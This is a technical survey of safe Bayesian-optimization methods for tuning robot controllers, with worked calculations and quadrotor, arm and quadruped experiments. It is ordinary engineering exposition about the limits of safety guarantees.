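# Safe Learning-Based Controller Tuning in Real Deployments: What Failed, What Protected the Machines, and What Carries Over to AI Agents

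## What safe learning-based tuning is and what it promises

Safe learning-based tuning is a family of methods for adjusting a working machine's controller by trial while trying never to run the machine at a harmful setting. A controller is the rule, usually software, that turns measurements into commands. Many automatic tuners choose new values for the adjustable numbers in that rule, run the machine with them briefly, score the result and use the score to pick the next values. A safe tuner must also predict, before each trial, whether the machine will stay within its limits, even at settings nobody has tried.

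### Controllers, gains and tuning on the machine

Controller tuning means choosing a controller's gains or other adjustable numbers, such as temperature setpoints and magnet currents. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema et al., 2026) introduces the subject with the textbook example of a cart that balances a pole. The controller measures four things (the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and how fast it is tipping), multiplies each by a separate gain and adds the results to get the push on the cart. Gains that are too small let the pole drift before the cart reacts, while gains that are too large make the cart overshoot. Past some point, each correction is larger than the error it is meant to fix, so the swings grow until something breaks or someone presses the stop button.

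Engineers usually get a first guess at a controller's settings from a mathematical model of the machine, but the model always leaves something out. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) tuned a drone whose on-board controller was a black box from the manufacturer, and nobody had a model of its time delays. Cameras and vision software are even harder to model. Engineers therefore finish the tuning on the real machine, traditionally by hand. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) point out in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that each trial takes time, wears the machine and returns only a noisy measurement.

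### Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process

Bayesian optimization suits this situation because it needs few trials. It treats the machine as a black box that takes settings and returns a score. After every trial, it fits a statistical model to all the results so far and uses the model to choose the next settings.

The model is nearly always a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untried setting. Before any trial, both are the same everywhere, and the prediction is usually zero. A formula called the kernel determines how strongly the results at two settings are correlated, given the distance between them. Each trial pulls nearby predictions towards the measured value and reduces the uncertainty there, while predictions and uncertainty far away stay close to their starting values. The length-scale, a parameter of the kernel, controls how far apart two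 settings can be and still be expected to behave alike. The common squared-exponential kernel assumes an extremely smooth function, while the Matérn kernels, popular in robotics, allow rougher ones.

The simplest rule for choosing the next trial adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted performance and picks the setting with the highest total. It therefore favours settings predicted to perform well and settings about which the model has little information. In the cart-pole example, Stenger and colleagues tuned a single gain between −10 and −2, starting with three random trials. Their program, which used a more elaborate rule of the same kind, next tried −10, the edge of the permitted range, because the predicted performance there was good and the uncertainty was high. After about ten steps, the model had located the best gain accurately despite noisy results.

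That jump to the edge is harmless on an illustrative cart, but it could end the experiment on a flying drone. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) explains that ordinary Bayesian optimization often runs unstable controllers early in the search because informative trials tend to lie far from the current controller.

### The SafeOpt loop

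The standard remedy is SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. The name now covers a family of algorithms that try only settings in a safe set, the settings that the model currently certifies as satisfying every constraint. We write the constraint as a quantity g that must stay at or below 0, such as the peak overshoot minus the largest overshoot the engineer will accept. (Sui and colleagues instead wrote it as a reward that must stay above a threshold.) One round goes as follows.

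1. The engineer supplies at least one safe starting point, a setting known to be safe before learning begins. A sluggish but stable controller will do.
2. For every candidate setting, the Gaussian process gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for g. The algorithm draws an interval from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, where β is the confidence multiplier.
3. A setting enters the safe set if even the pessimistic end of its interval respects the limit, so μ + βσ ≤ 0.
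4. Inside the safe set, the algorithm marks two groups. The "maximizers" are settings that might still turn out to be the best. The "expanders" are settings where a favourable result would let new settings into the safe set.
5. Out of both groups together, it takes the setting with the widest interval, runs the machine there, adds the result to the data and returns to step 2.

The original algorithm did step 3 slightly differently, using the Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast a measured quantity can change as a setting changes. If g is at most −0.5 at one setting, it is at most −0.5 + L·d at any setting a distance d away, and that second setting is safe if the sum is at or below 0. In 2015, Berkenkamp and his co-authors dropped L because it was one more number to tune, and computed the safe set directly from the intervals.

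Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that also stayed inside the safe set but always tried the most promising setting there. On average, the simpler rule ended further from the best result because it neglected expanders, mediocre settings near the boundary that were the only route to better ones. SafeOpt does try them, and in practice it uses almost all its early trials to expand the safe set.

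The 2015 paper tested the algorithm on random synthetic functions, a database of film ratings and recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries, but not on a machine. On the functions that matched the model exactly, the algorithm was very unlikely to pick a value below the threshold. On the real data, unsafe picks were very rare, but some occurred.

The first version tied safety to performance, which is a poor fit for machines. A controller with high gains can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot or demand more from the motors than they can deliver. The 2016 version by Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore gives each safety constraint its own model, separate from the performance score, and allows a setting only if it meets every constraint.

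### A worked example

The arithmetic of step 3 fits on the back of an envelope. Suppose that g has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and that a single noise-free trial at the starting point gives g = −0.8. Take the squared-exponential kernel. At a distance of d length-scales from the trial, the correlation with the measured value is

ρ = exp(−d²/2),

the prediction is −0.8ρ and the standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²). The setting counts as safe if

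−0.8ρ + β√(1 − ρ²) ≤ 0, which means d ≤ √ln(1 + (0.8/β)²).

For β = 2, the limit is about 0.385 length-scales. At half a length-scale, the model still predicts −0.71, well within the safe range, but the standard deviation is 0.47. This puts the pessimistic end of the interval at +0.23, so the setting stays off limits.

If the engineer sets the length-scale to 0.2 on a gain that runs from 0 to 1, the safe region reaches 0.077 to either side of the starting point. With a length-scale of 0.5, it reaches 0.193. Raising β to 3 cuts the radius to about 0.26 length-scales, or 0.052 and 0.131. The machine and the single measurement are the same in all four cases, so the size of the "safe" region differs only because of the two numbers the engineer chose. The difference grows with the number of gains. Raising the length-scale from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the region 2.5 times as wide along each gain, so with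 two gains its area grows more than sixfold.

Suppose the real machine crosses its limit 0.1 away from the starting point. An engineer who chose 0.2 has no problem yet, but for one who chose 0.5, the algorithm lists unsafe settings as safe after its first trial. Raising β from 2 to 3 doesn't fix this, because the algorithm still lists settings up to 0.131 away as safe.

The safe region also grows quickly. If the second trial is at the right-hand edge of the safe set (with β = 2) and again returns −0.8, the region on that side grows from 0.385 to about 0.94 length-scales. Even on the untested left side, it grows to about 0.56, because after two equal readings the model predicts a roughly flat function nearby. This extrapolation lets SafeOpt cover a useful range in a few dozen trials, but with a length-scale that is too long, it can also classify unsafe settings as safe.

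### The guarantee and its assumptions

The user of SafeOpt picks an acceptable failure probability δ, say 5%. Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in the entire run is safe and, after a finite number of trials, the algorithm can name a setting within a chosen tolerance of the best one it can safely reach. SafeOpt will never reach a better region that lies beyond a strip of unsafe settings, and Sui and colleagues show that no algorithm with the same knowledge could reach it without risking a violation.

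Here is what has to be true for the proof to apply:

- The starting point really is safe.
- The kernel, including its length-scale, suits the true function. Engineers normally fix it before the first trial, because re-estimating it from the trials that the algorithm itself selects can leave the true function outside the intervals.
- The user knows an RKHS norm bound, an assumed upper limit B on how complex the unknown function is. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the collection of functions that the kernel can build.)
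- In the original version, the user also knows the Lipschitz constant.
- Measurement noise averages out to zero and has a known bound. Later proofs allow unbounded noise, provided that large errors are rare enough.
- The algorithm computes β from the formula in the proof.
- The candidate settings form a finite list, so a continuous range of gains has to become a grid.
- The function stays the same from trial to trial, and one trial does not alter the conditions of the next. A machine that warms up or wears breaks this unless the model accounts for it.

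The guarantee is also implicitly limited to the quantities that someone chose to measure and constrain, so it does not cover a hazard that nobody wrote down as a constraint.

The norm bound, B, helps determine β. In the 2015 formula, the multiplier is the square root of 2B + 300γ·log³(t/δ), where t is the number of trials and γ measures how much t trials could reveal about the function. For the tenth trial, with δ at 5% and both B and γ at only 1, the multiplier is about 211 standard deviations. In the worked example, this would shrink the safe radius to 0.004 length-scales, and the search would stall. In a later revision of their 2016 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a much tighter result, published in 2017, in which the multiplier is B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)), where σ is the size of the noise. With noise of 0.1 and γ of 10, this gives a usable 2.5 when B is 1 and 11.5 when B is 10.

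The safety guarantee therefore depends on B, which engineers cannot look up. Fiedler and colleagues concluded in 2025 that at present nobody can reliably derive it from ordinary engineering knowledge. When the trials are noise-free, as in the worked example, the second term of the later formula is zero and the multiplier β equals B. Choosing β = 2 in that example means assuming that the norm of g is at most 2, and few people who enter that value would realise they are making this assumption.

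Practitioners mostly set β to a fixed value of 2 or 3. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) stress in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that this invalidates the safety proof, and their simulated runs with β = 2 produced safety violations. They propose a variant whose safety depends only on the Lipschitz constant and bounded noise. Stenger and colleagues, however, think fixed values may still produce usefully cautious behaviour.

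Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that a constant β roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, whereas the theorem limits it over the whole run. If the model is exactly right, a setting on the very edge of the safe set at β = 2 has a 2.3% chance of violating the constraint. Thirty independent trials at such settings would produce at least one violation about half the time, so "95% confidence" on a plot of the model does not mean a 95% chance of a run without violations. At β = 3, the chance of at least one violation in thirty trials falls to about 4%. Real runs should do better, since many trials fall well inside the edge.

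### Safe, constrained and crash-tolerant optimization

A constraint violation is a trial in which a measured quantity crosses its stated limit, whether or not damage follows. Methods differ in how many violations they allow, and their names are easy to confuse.

Constrained optimization requires only the final solution to satisfy the constraints, while safe optimization requires every trial to satisfy them. Stenger and colleagues illustrate the first with minimising a controller's energy use. This needs a limit on tracking error, because otherwise the best solution is to set all gains to zero and do nothing, but a few trials that exceed the limit do little harm. Their example of safe optimization is a chemical reactor whose temperature must never pass a critical value.

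Some methods take a middle position and allow a fixed budget of failures. Others expect crashes and learn from them, even though a crashed trial returns no score, only the fact that it crashed. Fiedler and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that SafeOpt is the wrong tool when a fall does the robot no harm, because allowing a few falls permits bolder exploration and produces a better final controller. That seems right, so it is useful to ask of any deployment whether one bad trial would have damaged anything. If not, a clean safety record is weaker evidence for the method than it appears.

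### Safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning goes further than tuning by learning a rule for acting, often a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, from the rewards that follow its actions. Safe reinforcement learning tries to do this while respecting constraints. This is harder because each action changes the machine's state, and so changes which later actions are safe. An action that is harmless in itself can still lead to a state with no safe way out. One early approach, which Sui and colleagues discuss, permits only behaviour from which the system can recover with high probability. They note that such behaviour does not always exist and that the method is not guaranteed to converge.

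SafeOpt avoids the problem by leaving moment-to-moment control to a conventional controller and adjusting only its settings between trials. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), which develops a two-stage version of SafeOpt, attributes the simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees to this approach. Tuning also needs far less data. Stenger and colleagues estimate that typical deep reinforcement learning needs millions of interactions with the machine or a simulator, while tuning a controller of known form takes tens of experiments. However, the tuned controller can never perform better than that form allows.

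### How much evidence there is

Reported successes in this field range from an afternoon in a laboratory to years of service, so it helps to distinguish three grades: a demonstration is a short supervised experiment, a field trial is a time-limited test in normal service, and routine operation is lasting everyday use. A demonstration can establish that a method works on real hardware, with its noise and delays. It can show little about how the method performs when bearings wear, the weather changes, or its developers are no longer there to supervise it.

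The best count of the published work comes from a September 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues. They found 110 studies, published up to 2025, in which Bayesian optimization tuned a controller directly on hardware. They searched leading robotics and control journals and conferences and added some studies from elsewhere, but they don't claim the list is exhaustive. Of the 110 studies, 57 used Bayesian optimization without extensions, 10 handled unknown constraints, and 16, about one in seven, used safe exploration. The great majority tuned fewer than ten parameters.

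The review lists the studies by application and, separately, by method. Matching the two lists shows where the safe methods went:

| Application | Studies | With safe exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstrators | 26 | 6 |
| Walking and other locomotion | 28 | 2 |
| Industry and process control | 11 | 5 |
| Robotic manipulation | 17 | 1 |
| Medical devices | 17 | 0 |
| Cars | 5 | 1 |
| Other | 8 | 1 |

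(Two studies appear under two applications, so the middle column adds up to 112.)

Few studies use safe exploration, but nearly half of the industrial ones do, and a bad trial there is likely to be expensive. None of the medical-device studies do, which is odd because therapy for spinal injuries was one of the problems for which Sui and colleagues designed SafeOpt. Those studies may have kept people safe by other means, such as allowing only a narrow range of settings.

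A study on an industrial machine is not necessarily a field trial, let alone routine operation, and the review does not grade its entries by that distinction. It describes the laboratory group as mainly showing that a new method works on hardware in principle. A count of academic papers probably also misses some everyday use, since a company that tunes its drives this way has little reason to publish it. Stenger and colleagues call Bayesian optimization important but often hidden, and cite a Google service that has used it on more than 70 million problems, few of which can have appeared in a journal.

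## Quadrotors in the laboratory

SafeOpt first ran on a physical robot in 2015, when Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a consumer quadrotor. They then flew SafeOpt-MC, a version with several separate constraints. In 2023, a group at RWTH Aachen University tested what happens when the drone itself changes. All of these flights were demonstrations in rooms with tracking cameras.

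### Thirty flights with two gains

The 2015 experiment concerned movement along one horizontal axis. A drone moves forward by tilting, so the controller turned position and speed into a desired tilt u:

u = k₁(x − r) + k₂v

Here x is the drone's position, r is the target and v is the speed. The manufacturer's on-board controller then produced the tilt. Negative gains steer the drone towards its target, and positive gains drive it away.

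In each trial, the target jumped by one metre and a program scored the next five seconds. The score C was minus a weighted sum of squared position errors, speeds, tilt angles, rotation rates and commands. A setting counted as safe if C − 0.95·C₀ was at least 0, where C₀ was the score of the starting gains. The aim was to exclude controllers much worse than the first one. (Taken literally, the formula does something else. Because C is negative, it demands a controller at least 5% better than the first, and the starting gains themselves would fail. The real floor presumably lay slightly below the starting score, since SafeOpt needs some slack there before it can certify any neighbouring setting.)

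The search covered 10,000 combinations of two gains, each between −0.6 and 0.1, and started with both at −0.4. These starting gains kept the drone stable but performed poorly, and lower gains made it unstable. Berkenkamp and his co-authors set β to 2 and the length-scale for each gain to 0.05, a fourteenth of its range. Their workshop summary of the same experiment describes a stricter bound of three standard deviations.

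The algorithm stayed close to the starting gains for the first three trials, then tried widely spread gains to expand the safe set, and finally concentrated on the best region. In 30 trials, or two and a half minutes of scored flight, it never tried a setting that performed below the floor. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started by setting both gains to 0.1, where the model was most uncertain, and the drone is unstable at those gains.

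The tuned drone made the one-metre move quickly and smoothly, but the improvement appears only in plots, with no percentage. The safety record is also short. If each trial had a 5% risk of a violation, 30 trials in a row without one would still happen about one time in five.

### A crash under the wrong constraint

For the next experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a more elaborate controller, which first computes the acceleration the drone needs and then works out the tilt that produces it:

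acceleration = (r − x)/τ² + (2ζ/τ)(v_r − v)

Here v_r is the target's speed. The algorithm tuned the time constant τ, which sets how fast the drone approaches its target, and the damping ratio ζ, which suppresses swinging. It started from τ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.8. The task was again a one-metre step, but the score now included only the position error.

When only that score was limited, the algorithm classified time constants down to 0.3 as safe. The controller divides the position error by τ², so lowering τ from 0.9 to 0.3 makes the drone react nine times as strongly to the same error. Such high gains also amplify measurement noise. The drone crashed badly, and the researchers stopped the run.

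A limit on position error alone did not rule out dangerous flying, so the statistics were probably not to blame. The 2015 score had included rotation rates and commands, so it penalised violent flying. That may explain why a limit on performance was enough then.

A second constraint fixed this by limiting the drone's rotation rate to 0.5 radians per second, about 29 degrees per second. The limit was tight, because the drone could hardly make the step with a peak below 0.4 radians per second. With both constraints, the algorithm explored higher damping instead of much smaller time constants, found a somewhat faster controller and stopped expanding its search before it violated a limit. The new constraint was still a proxy for the real hazard, and someone had to know that fast rotation is a sign of oscillation before the algorithm could use it.

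### Carrying results over to faster flight

The drone next followed a circle with a 1 m radius at 1 m/s. The constraints were a root-mean-square position error of at most 0.2 m and the same limit on rotation. With the starting settings, the drone lagged behind the moving target and flew too small a circle. The tuned settings corrected most of this, and every trial stayed within the limits.

The researchers then raised the speed. They gave the model the target speed as an extra input, called a context, which the algorithm takes into account but does not choose. The model could then use results at one speed to inform its predictions for nearby speeds, so the algorithm did not have to start again each time. At each step, the researchers chose the highest speed for which the model could already certify at least one setting. They reached 1.8 m/s, where the drone needs more than three times as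 much sideways acceleration as at 1 m/s. Above that speed, no setting met the limit on position error.

The best settings changed with speed. Small time constants worked well at 1 m/s but became unsafe at higher speeds, where the drone reached the limits of its motors. A setting can therefore become unsafe even when nothing on the drone has changed. The method handled this because the researchers knew the speed and gave it to the model as an input. Its safety proof assumes that at least one safe setting is known for every context in which the machine operates. If none is known, the algorithm has to stop and request expert input.

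### What else kept the AR.Drone safe

Several things besides the algorithm protected these flights. Overhead cameras measured the drone's position and orientation, so the scores contained little sensor noise. The algorithm could not alter the manufacturer's controller, which made the fast corrections needed to hold a tilt angle. Fixed controllers held the height and heading. Each step trial lasted only five seconds, and there was almost no wind.

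The researchers also supplied a good deal of knowledge by choosing a stable starting point and fixing the length-scales in advance. For the second controller, these length-scales turned out to be more cautious than necessary. The range of gains, however, gave no protection in the 2015 experiment, because the researchers deliberately included gains certain to crash the drone to test the algorithm. They note that an engineer would leave these gains out in practice.

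Neither paper mentions a net, a tether or an automatic cut-off. The one serious crash ended a run but did not stop the research, so a bad trial was tolerable.

### When the drone changes

SafeOpt assumes that the machine being controlled stays the same. In *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023) deliberately changed the machine. They used a palm-sized drone, the Crazyflie 2.1, along with 12 tracking cameras and a computer on the ground. Their algorithm, event-triggered SafeOpt (ETSO), tuned four gains of the position controller, each between 0 and 10. Many combinations in that range were unstable. A safe but mediocre set of gains from the drone's own software served as both the starting point and the backup controller.

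In the most severe test, the researchers multiplied all the gains of the separate attitude controller, which controls the drone's tilt, by a constant factor (0.40 on the real drone). This had the same effect as if the drone's moment of inertia were 2.5 times larger than its software assumed, making it harder to rotate. The position gains still had the same function, but their old scores were no longer a reliable guide to how the drone would fly with them.

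ETSO looks for such a change after every round of flight. It compares the measured score with the model's prediction and raises an alarm if

|measured − predicted| > √ρ · (¾σ + ¼σₙ)

where σ is the model's uncertainty at the gains just flown and σₙ is the measurement noise. The factor ρ depends on the tolerated rate of false alarms and grows slowly with the number of rounds since the last reset. The theory behind the test uses the full σ and σₙ. Holzapfel and her co-authors reduced both because the theoretical threshold grows so large over time that it can miss real changes.

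After an alarm, four things happen:

1. ETSO discards all its data except the latest measurement.
2. The drone flies a round with the backup controller.
3. ETSO sets a new safety floor relative to the backup's score in that round.
4. SafeOpt starts again from there.

Because of the third step, the definition of "safe" depends on how well the backup flies after the change. If the backup flies worse, the minimum performance that counts as safe drops too.

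The safety argument depends on strong assumptions. The backup must be stable after every possible change, changes must be far enough apart, and ETSO must detect every change that matters. When a change happens, the gains in use must also keep the drone in the air until the round ends, because the alarm needs a completed score. Holzapfel and colleagues suggest that methods that intervene during a round, as some robots' backup controllers do, could help where this last assumption fails.

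By a rough calculation, the alarm is much less sensitive while ETSO is exploring than after it has settled on one controller. ETSO scales the scores so that the backup gets about −1, which puts the safety floor at about −1.23. The measured noise was 0.016. If the tolerated false-alarm rate is 10% and ten rounds have passed, √ρ is about 4. Once ETSO has settled and σ is down to 0.01, a deviation of 0.05 sets off the alarm. During exploration, at gains where σ is 0.1, the deviation has to exceed 0.32. That is more than the gap of about 0.23 between the backup's score and the floor, so a change could push a setting below the floor without raising an alarm. In all the tests, the change came after ETSO's learning phase had ended, when detection is easiest.

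### The results, and the battery

Because of limited battery life, the hardware tests had too few rounds to find the best gains. In simulation, each run had 60 rounds, with learning in the first 15. On the real drone, the attitude test had 20 rounds, with 9 for learning, and a test that added climbs and descents to the flight path had 16, with 7 for learning.

The battery also affected the safety margin. Holzapfel and colleagues knew that a multiplier growing over time would be more conservative, but they chose a constant β = 2 because it speeds up learning. The length-scales came from simulation, so the real drone did not have to use any rounds to find them.

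They compared ETSO with two forms of ordinary SafeOpt. One stopped learning after the same number of rounds and kept its best controller, while the other went on searching. These are the crashes after the change to the attitude controller:

| Test | ETSO | SafeOpt, stops learning | SafeOpt, keeps searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, gains × 0.65 | none | none | 50 of 50 runs |
| Real drone, gains × 0.40 | none | 2 of 10 runs | 2 of 10 runs |

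The simulation is the clearest evidence that relying on old data can be dangerous. SafeOpt kept trying gains that had been safe before the change, and the drone eventually crashed in every run. The hardware result also supports this, but the evidence is weak because ten runs without a crash would still occur about 11% of the time if ETSO's true crash rate were also 20%.

The version that had stopped learning was no longer exploring, so its two crashes need a different explanation. Holzapfel and colleagues point to the gains from the previous round, which still influenced the drone's motion even after they added a pause between rounds. SafeOpt's proof assumes there is no such effect, but it is hard to avoid on a machine that stays in the air between rounds.

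When the new path included climbs and descents, ETSO also flew better than the version that had stopped learning. When the path changed from a figure eight to an hourglass in the same plane, the scores hardly changed and ETSO correctly did not reset. After the attitude change on the real drone, ETSO and the version that kept searching performed about equally well, but that comparison leaves out the runs that crashed, which makes ordinary SafeOpt look better than it was.

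Few others have tried this on hardware. Only two of the 110 studies in the review by Stenger and colleagues deal with a plant that changes over time. ETSO suits abrupt, infrequent changes. Slow drift, such as in buildings' temperature sensors, is harder to catch because the change in any one round may be too small to look surprising.

### Drones in the open

These flights show that SafeOpt can tune two to four gains on a real drone in at most a few dozen short trials. They are much weaker evidence about tuning outdoors, where a crash may hurt someone. Outdoor drones usually rely on satellite positioning instead of the laboratory's cameras, which makes the scores noisier and slows both the learning and ETSO's alarm. ETSO also needs stable periods between changes, but wind can change several times within one trial. A context could account for wind, but only if the drone can measure it.

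Wind is already a problem for other safety methods. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (2025) describes physical tests in which a quadrotor had to follow a circle while staying out of a forbidden region. Three conventional safety controllers settled into unsafe paths when wind blew across the course. A controller that learned the disturbance in flight improved quickly, but only after the wind had hit the quadrotor.

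As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of safe Bayesian optimization tuning a drone outdoors or in commercial service. Stenger and colleagues class all five quadrotor studies in their review as laboratory demonstrators.

People also tune drones outdoors by other methods. *On rapid parallel tuning of controllers of a swarm of MAVs* (Horla, Giernacki and colleagues, 2025) reports two runs in Prague with a pair of six-rotor drones that located themselves by GPS. The method tries two values of a gain within a range, discards the part of the range beyond the worse value, and repeats. It has no model of safety, but the researchers protected the drones by using simulations to set the permitted range.

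On a scale from 0 to 1, the best proportional gain was between 0.87 and 0.90 in simulation but between 0.59 and 0.64 outdoors. Part of the gap may be noise, since performance barely depended on the gains and each variant was run outdoors only once. Still, a safe starting point or a length-scale taken from a simulator, as the Crazyflie study's length-scales were, may not suit the real quadrotor.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Prediction of PID Controller Gains for Quadrotor UAVs* (2025) reports an outdoor flight in which learned gains held the drone's attitude more accurately than manually tuned ones. The flight tested the gains but gives no guarantee about the trials that produced them. *RouthSearch* (2025), a study of gain settings in flight software, cites two threads that hint at trouble in everyday tuning, both from the user forum of ArduPilot, a free autopilot program. One title reports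 a "wild ride" after a successful automatic tune and the other a catastrophic crash while the user was adjusting gains, though two titles cannot show how common such accidents are.

Some newer research restricts the learner more. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) lets the learner choose only from a library of controllers that engineers have certified in advance, and demonstrates this on hovering. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control* (2026) does much the same with a fixed set of gains. The learner can explore freely within the set, but the certificates depend on a mathematical model of the drone, and SafeOpt was meant to make such a model unnecessary. The gain-scheduling study leaves uncertain and changing environments to future work.

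Another approach is to adjust the gains continuously, without separate trials. *Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an algorithm that runs 500 times a second on a Crazyflie's own processor, and reports tests in changing wind and with a heavy payload. The algorithm can change the gains without waiting for a trial to finish, but it also lacks the pause that SafeOpt uses to check a new setting before the drone flies with it.

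## Robot arms and walking robots

SafeOpt uses results at nearby settings to certify new ones as safe, so its safe set spreads outwards from the starting point and stops at the first strip of unsafe settings. For example, if a robot arm follows its path acceptably with soft joints and very well with stiff ones, but shakes at the stiffnesses in between, a search that starts among the soft settings will never find the stiff ones.

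More trials on the near side don't solve this. *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) works out how far trials inside the region where an algorithm may sample can reduce uncertainty about settings outside it. That uncertainty usually has a floor above zero, and a setting whose floor is too high stays uncertified however long the search runs. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) points out that even linear control systems can have separate safe regions, and presents an algorithm that can cross the gap between them.

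### Taking over in the middle of a trial

SafeOpt chooses the gains, waits for the trial to end and reads the result. A robot, however, reports its position and speed many times a second, and many failures take a moment to develop. GoSafe uses that moment. It starts a trial with gains it cannot certify, watches the robot's state and switches to a backup controller before the robot crosses a limit. (ETSO, on the drones, used its backup only after a completed round.)

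The backup has to work from whatever position and speed the robot has at that instant. Gains that are safe from a standstill may not rescue a robot that is already tipping over. GoSafe therefore collects pairs, each made up of a set of gains and a state from which those gains keep the robot within its limits. It works in three stages:

1. It runs ordinary SafeOpt from the robot's usual starting state.
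2. It starts the robot from other states, using gains that the model certifies for them, to learn which gains can recover from where.
3. It tries gains from anywhere in the permitted range and switches to a backup if the robot reaches the border of the states for which it has one.

The second stage takes a lot of computation because the algorithm has to search a grid of states as well as gains. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) puts the practical limit at about three state variables. The hand of a robot arm needs six, three for position and three for speed.

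Their algorithm, GoSafeOpt, drops the second stage. If the robot completes a trial safely with a given set of gains, those gains are also safe starting from every state it passed through, because its next movements depend only on its present state and its controller. Each ordinary SafeOpt trial therefore supplies a list of backups without further trials, typically 50 to 100 on the arm.

After a spell of SafeOpt, GoSafeOpt picks the most uncertain gains outside the safe set and runs them. At every check, it compares the robot's current state x with the stored states. The trial continues only if at least one stored state xₛ satisfies

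m ≥ L(‖x − xₛ‖ + Ξ)

where m is a pessimistic estimate of the safety margin that the stored gains kept throughout their own trial. L is an upper limit on how fast this margin can shrink as the state changes, and Ξ is the furthest the robot can move between two measurements. If no stored state qualifies, the algorithm switches to the gains with the largest remaining margin and finishes the trial with them. It sets the interrupted gains aside and may retry them once it has more backups. If the trial ends without a switch, the new gains join the safe set and SafeOpt starts exploring around them.

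Under this rule, more frequent measurement lets the hand stray further from the stored path before the backup takes over. Suppose the stored gains kept the hand at least 5 cm from a wall, L is 1, the hand moves at up to 0.4 m/s and only its position matters. With 100 checks a second, Ξ is 4 mm, so the hand may stray 4.6 cm. With ten checks a second, Ξ is 4 cm, so it may stray only 1 cm. With five checks a second, Ξ is 8 cm, which is more than the 5 cm margin, so the algorithm would interrupt every trial at once.

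### What the switch requires

GoSafeOpt makes all of SafeOpt's assumptions and several more. Sensors must measure the robot's full state, meaning everything that affects its next movements. An unmeasured hot motor or delayed command would undermine the reasoning about stored states. The user must also know L and Ξ. Sukhija and colleagues say that Ξ can be hard to estimate and suggest estimating it through cautious experiments with the safe starting gains.

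The limit must apply to the robot's worst moment, such as its closest approach to an obstacle. A limit on a total, such as the energy used in a trial, doesn't work because the parts of the trial before and after the switch can each stay within the limit but exceed it together.

Most importantly, a working backup must exist when the algorithm switches. The proof guarantees one by requiring the switch to happen while a stored controller still has some margin left. If L or Ξ is too small, the algorithm may switch too late for any controller to save the robot.

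The algorithm is also guaranteed to find the best gains only under certain conditions. If good gains take the robot through states unlike any it has visited, the algorithm interrupts the trial even though the gains are harmless.

### The pendulum, the arm and the quadruped

The three tests described here were demonstrations. Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven horizontal arm with a hinged pole that the controller must keep upright. Sukhija and colleagues used a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Widmer, Kang and colleagues, 2023) applied GoSafeOpt to the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot.

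| | Pendulum | Arm | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 2 gains | 3 stiffness factors | 6 joint gains |
| Trials per run | 20 with SafeOpt, 100 from varied starting states, then the global search | 50 | 50, apparently for each of two gaits |
| Result | Slightly better than SafeOpt's best | Closer tracking than with SafeOpt or the factory settings | Much smaller joint errors than at the start |
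| Violations | None in several runs | None in three runs | None in three runs |
| Simulation | Not used in the tests | Gave ranges for the model settings and the switching rule | Compared the algorithms beforehand |

All three report the improvement in plots, without a percentage.

On the pendulum, sensors reported the state 50 times a second, and the limits kept both angles within 90 degrees of their targets. Most trials in the global search ended early, with the backup catching the pole. The search found a second safe region, but its best controller was only slightly better. A constrained optimizer that tolerates failures found a similar controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. It also used a length-scale ten times longer, so the method doesn't explain all of the difference in speed. Someone who only wanted good gains for a laboratory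 pendulum would probably choose the constrained optimizer and reset the pole after each failure, but Baumann and colleagues intend the global search for more fragile robots.

The arm had to follow a path without hitting a wall. Three tuned factors each multiplied the manufacturer's stiffness in one direction, so 1 meant the factory setting. Each factor could range from 0 to 1.2, and the search began with all three at 0.6. GoSafeOpt chose 1.2, the top of the range, for two of the factors, so even stiffer settings might have been better.

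A version of SafeOpt for larger searches also had no violations on the arm, but it found a worse controller. It was not necessarily trapped in one safe region, because Sukhija and colleagues could not establish that the real arm has separate ones. The practical version of their own method begins its global search after at most 20 local trials, so it may just have reached sooner the settings that SafeOpt would have found with more time.

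Their simulations provide stronger evidence. In a task with two parameters, a grid search confirmed that there was a safe region separate from the starting one. SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting point in 200 trials, while GoSafeOpt reached the separate region and came very close to the best setting. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, which means that about four of the 4,000 trials across 20 runs failed. The failures happened during the SafeOpt stage, when the algorithm tries certified settings and does not monitor the robot. Keeping the monitor on during those trials looks like a simple precaution.

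Before the real arm moved, the researchers also used the simulator to find ranges for the length-scales, β and the switching distance. They then fixed β and refined the other settings in careful experiments on the arm. The count of 50 trials seems to exclude those experiments.

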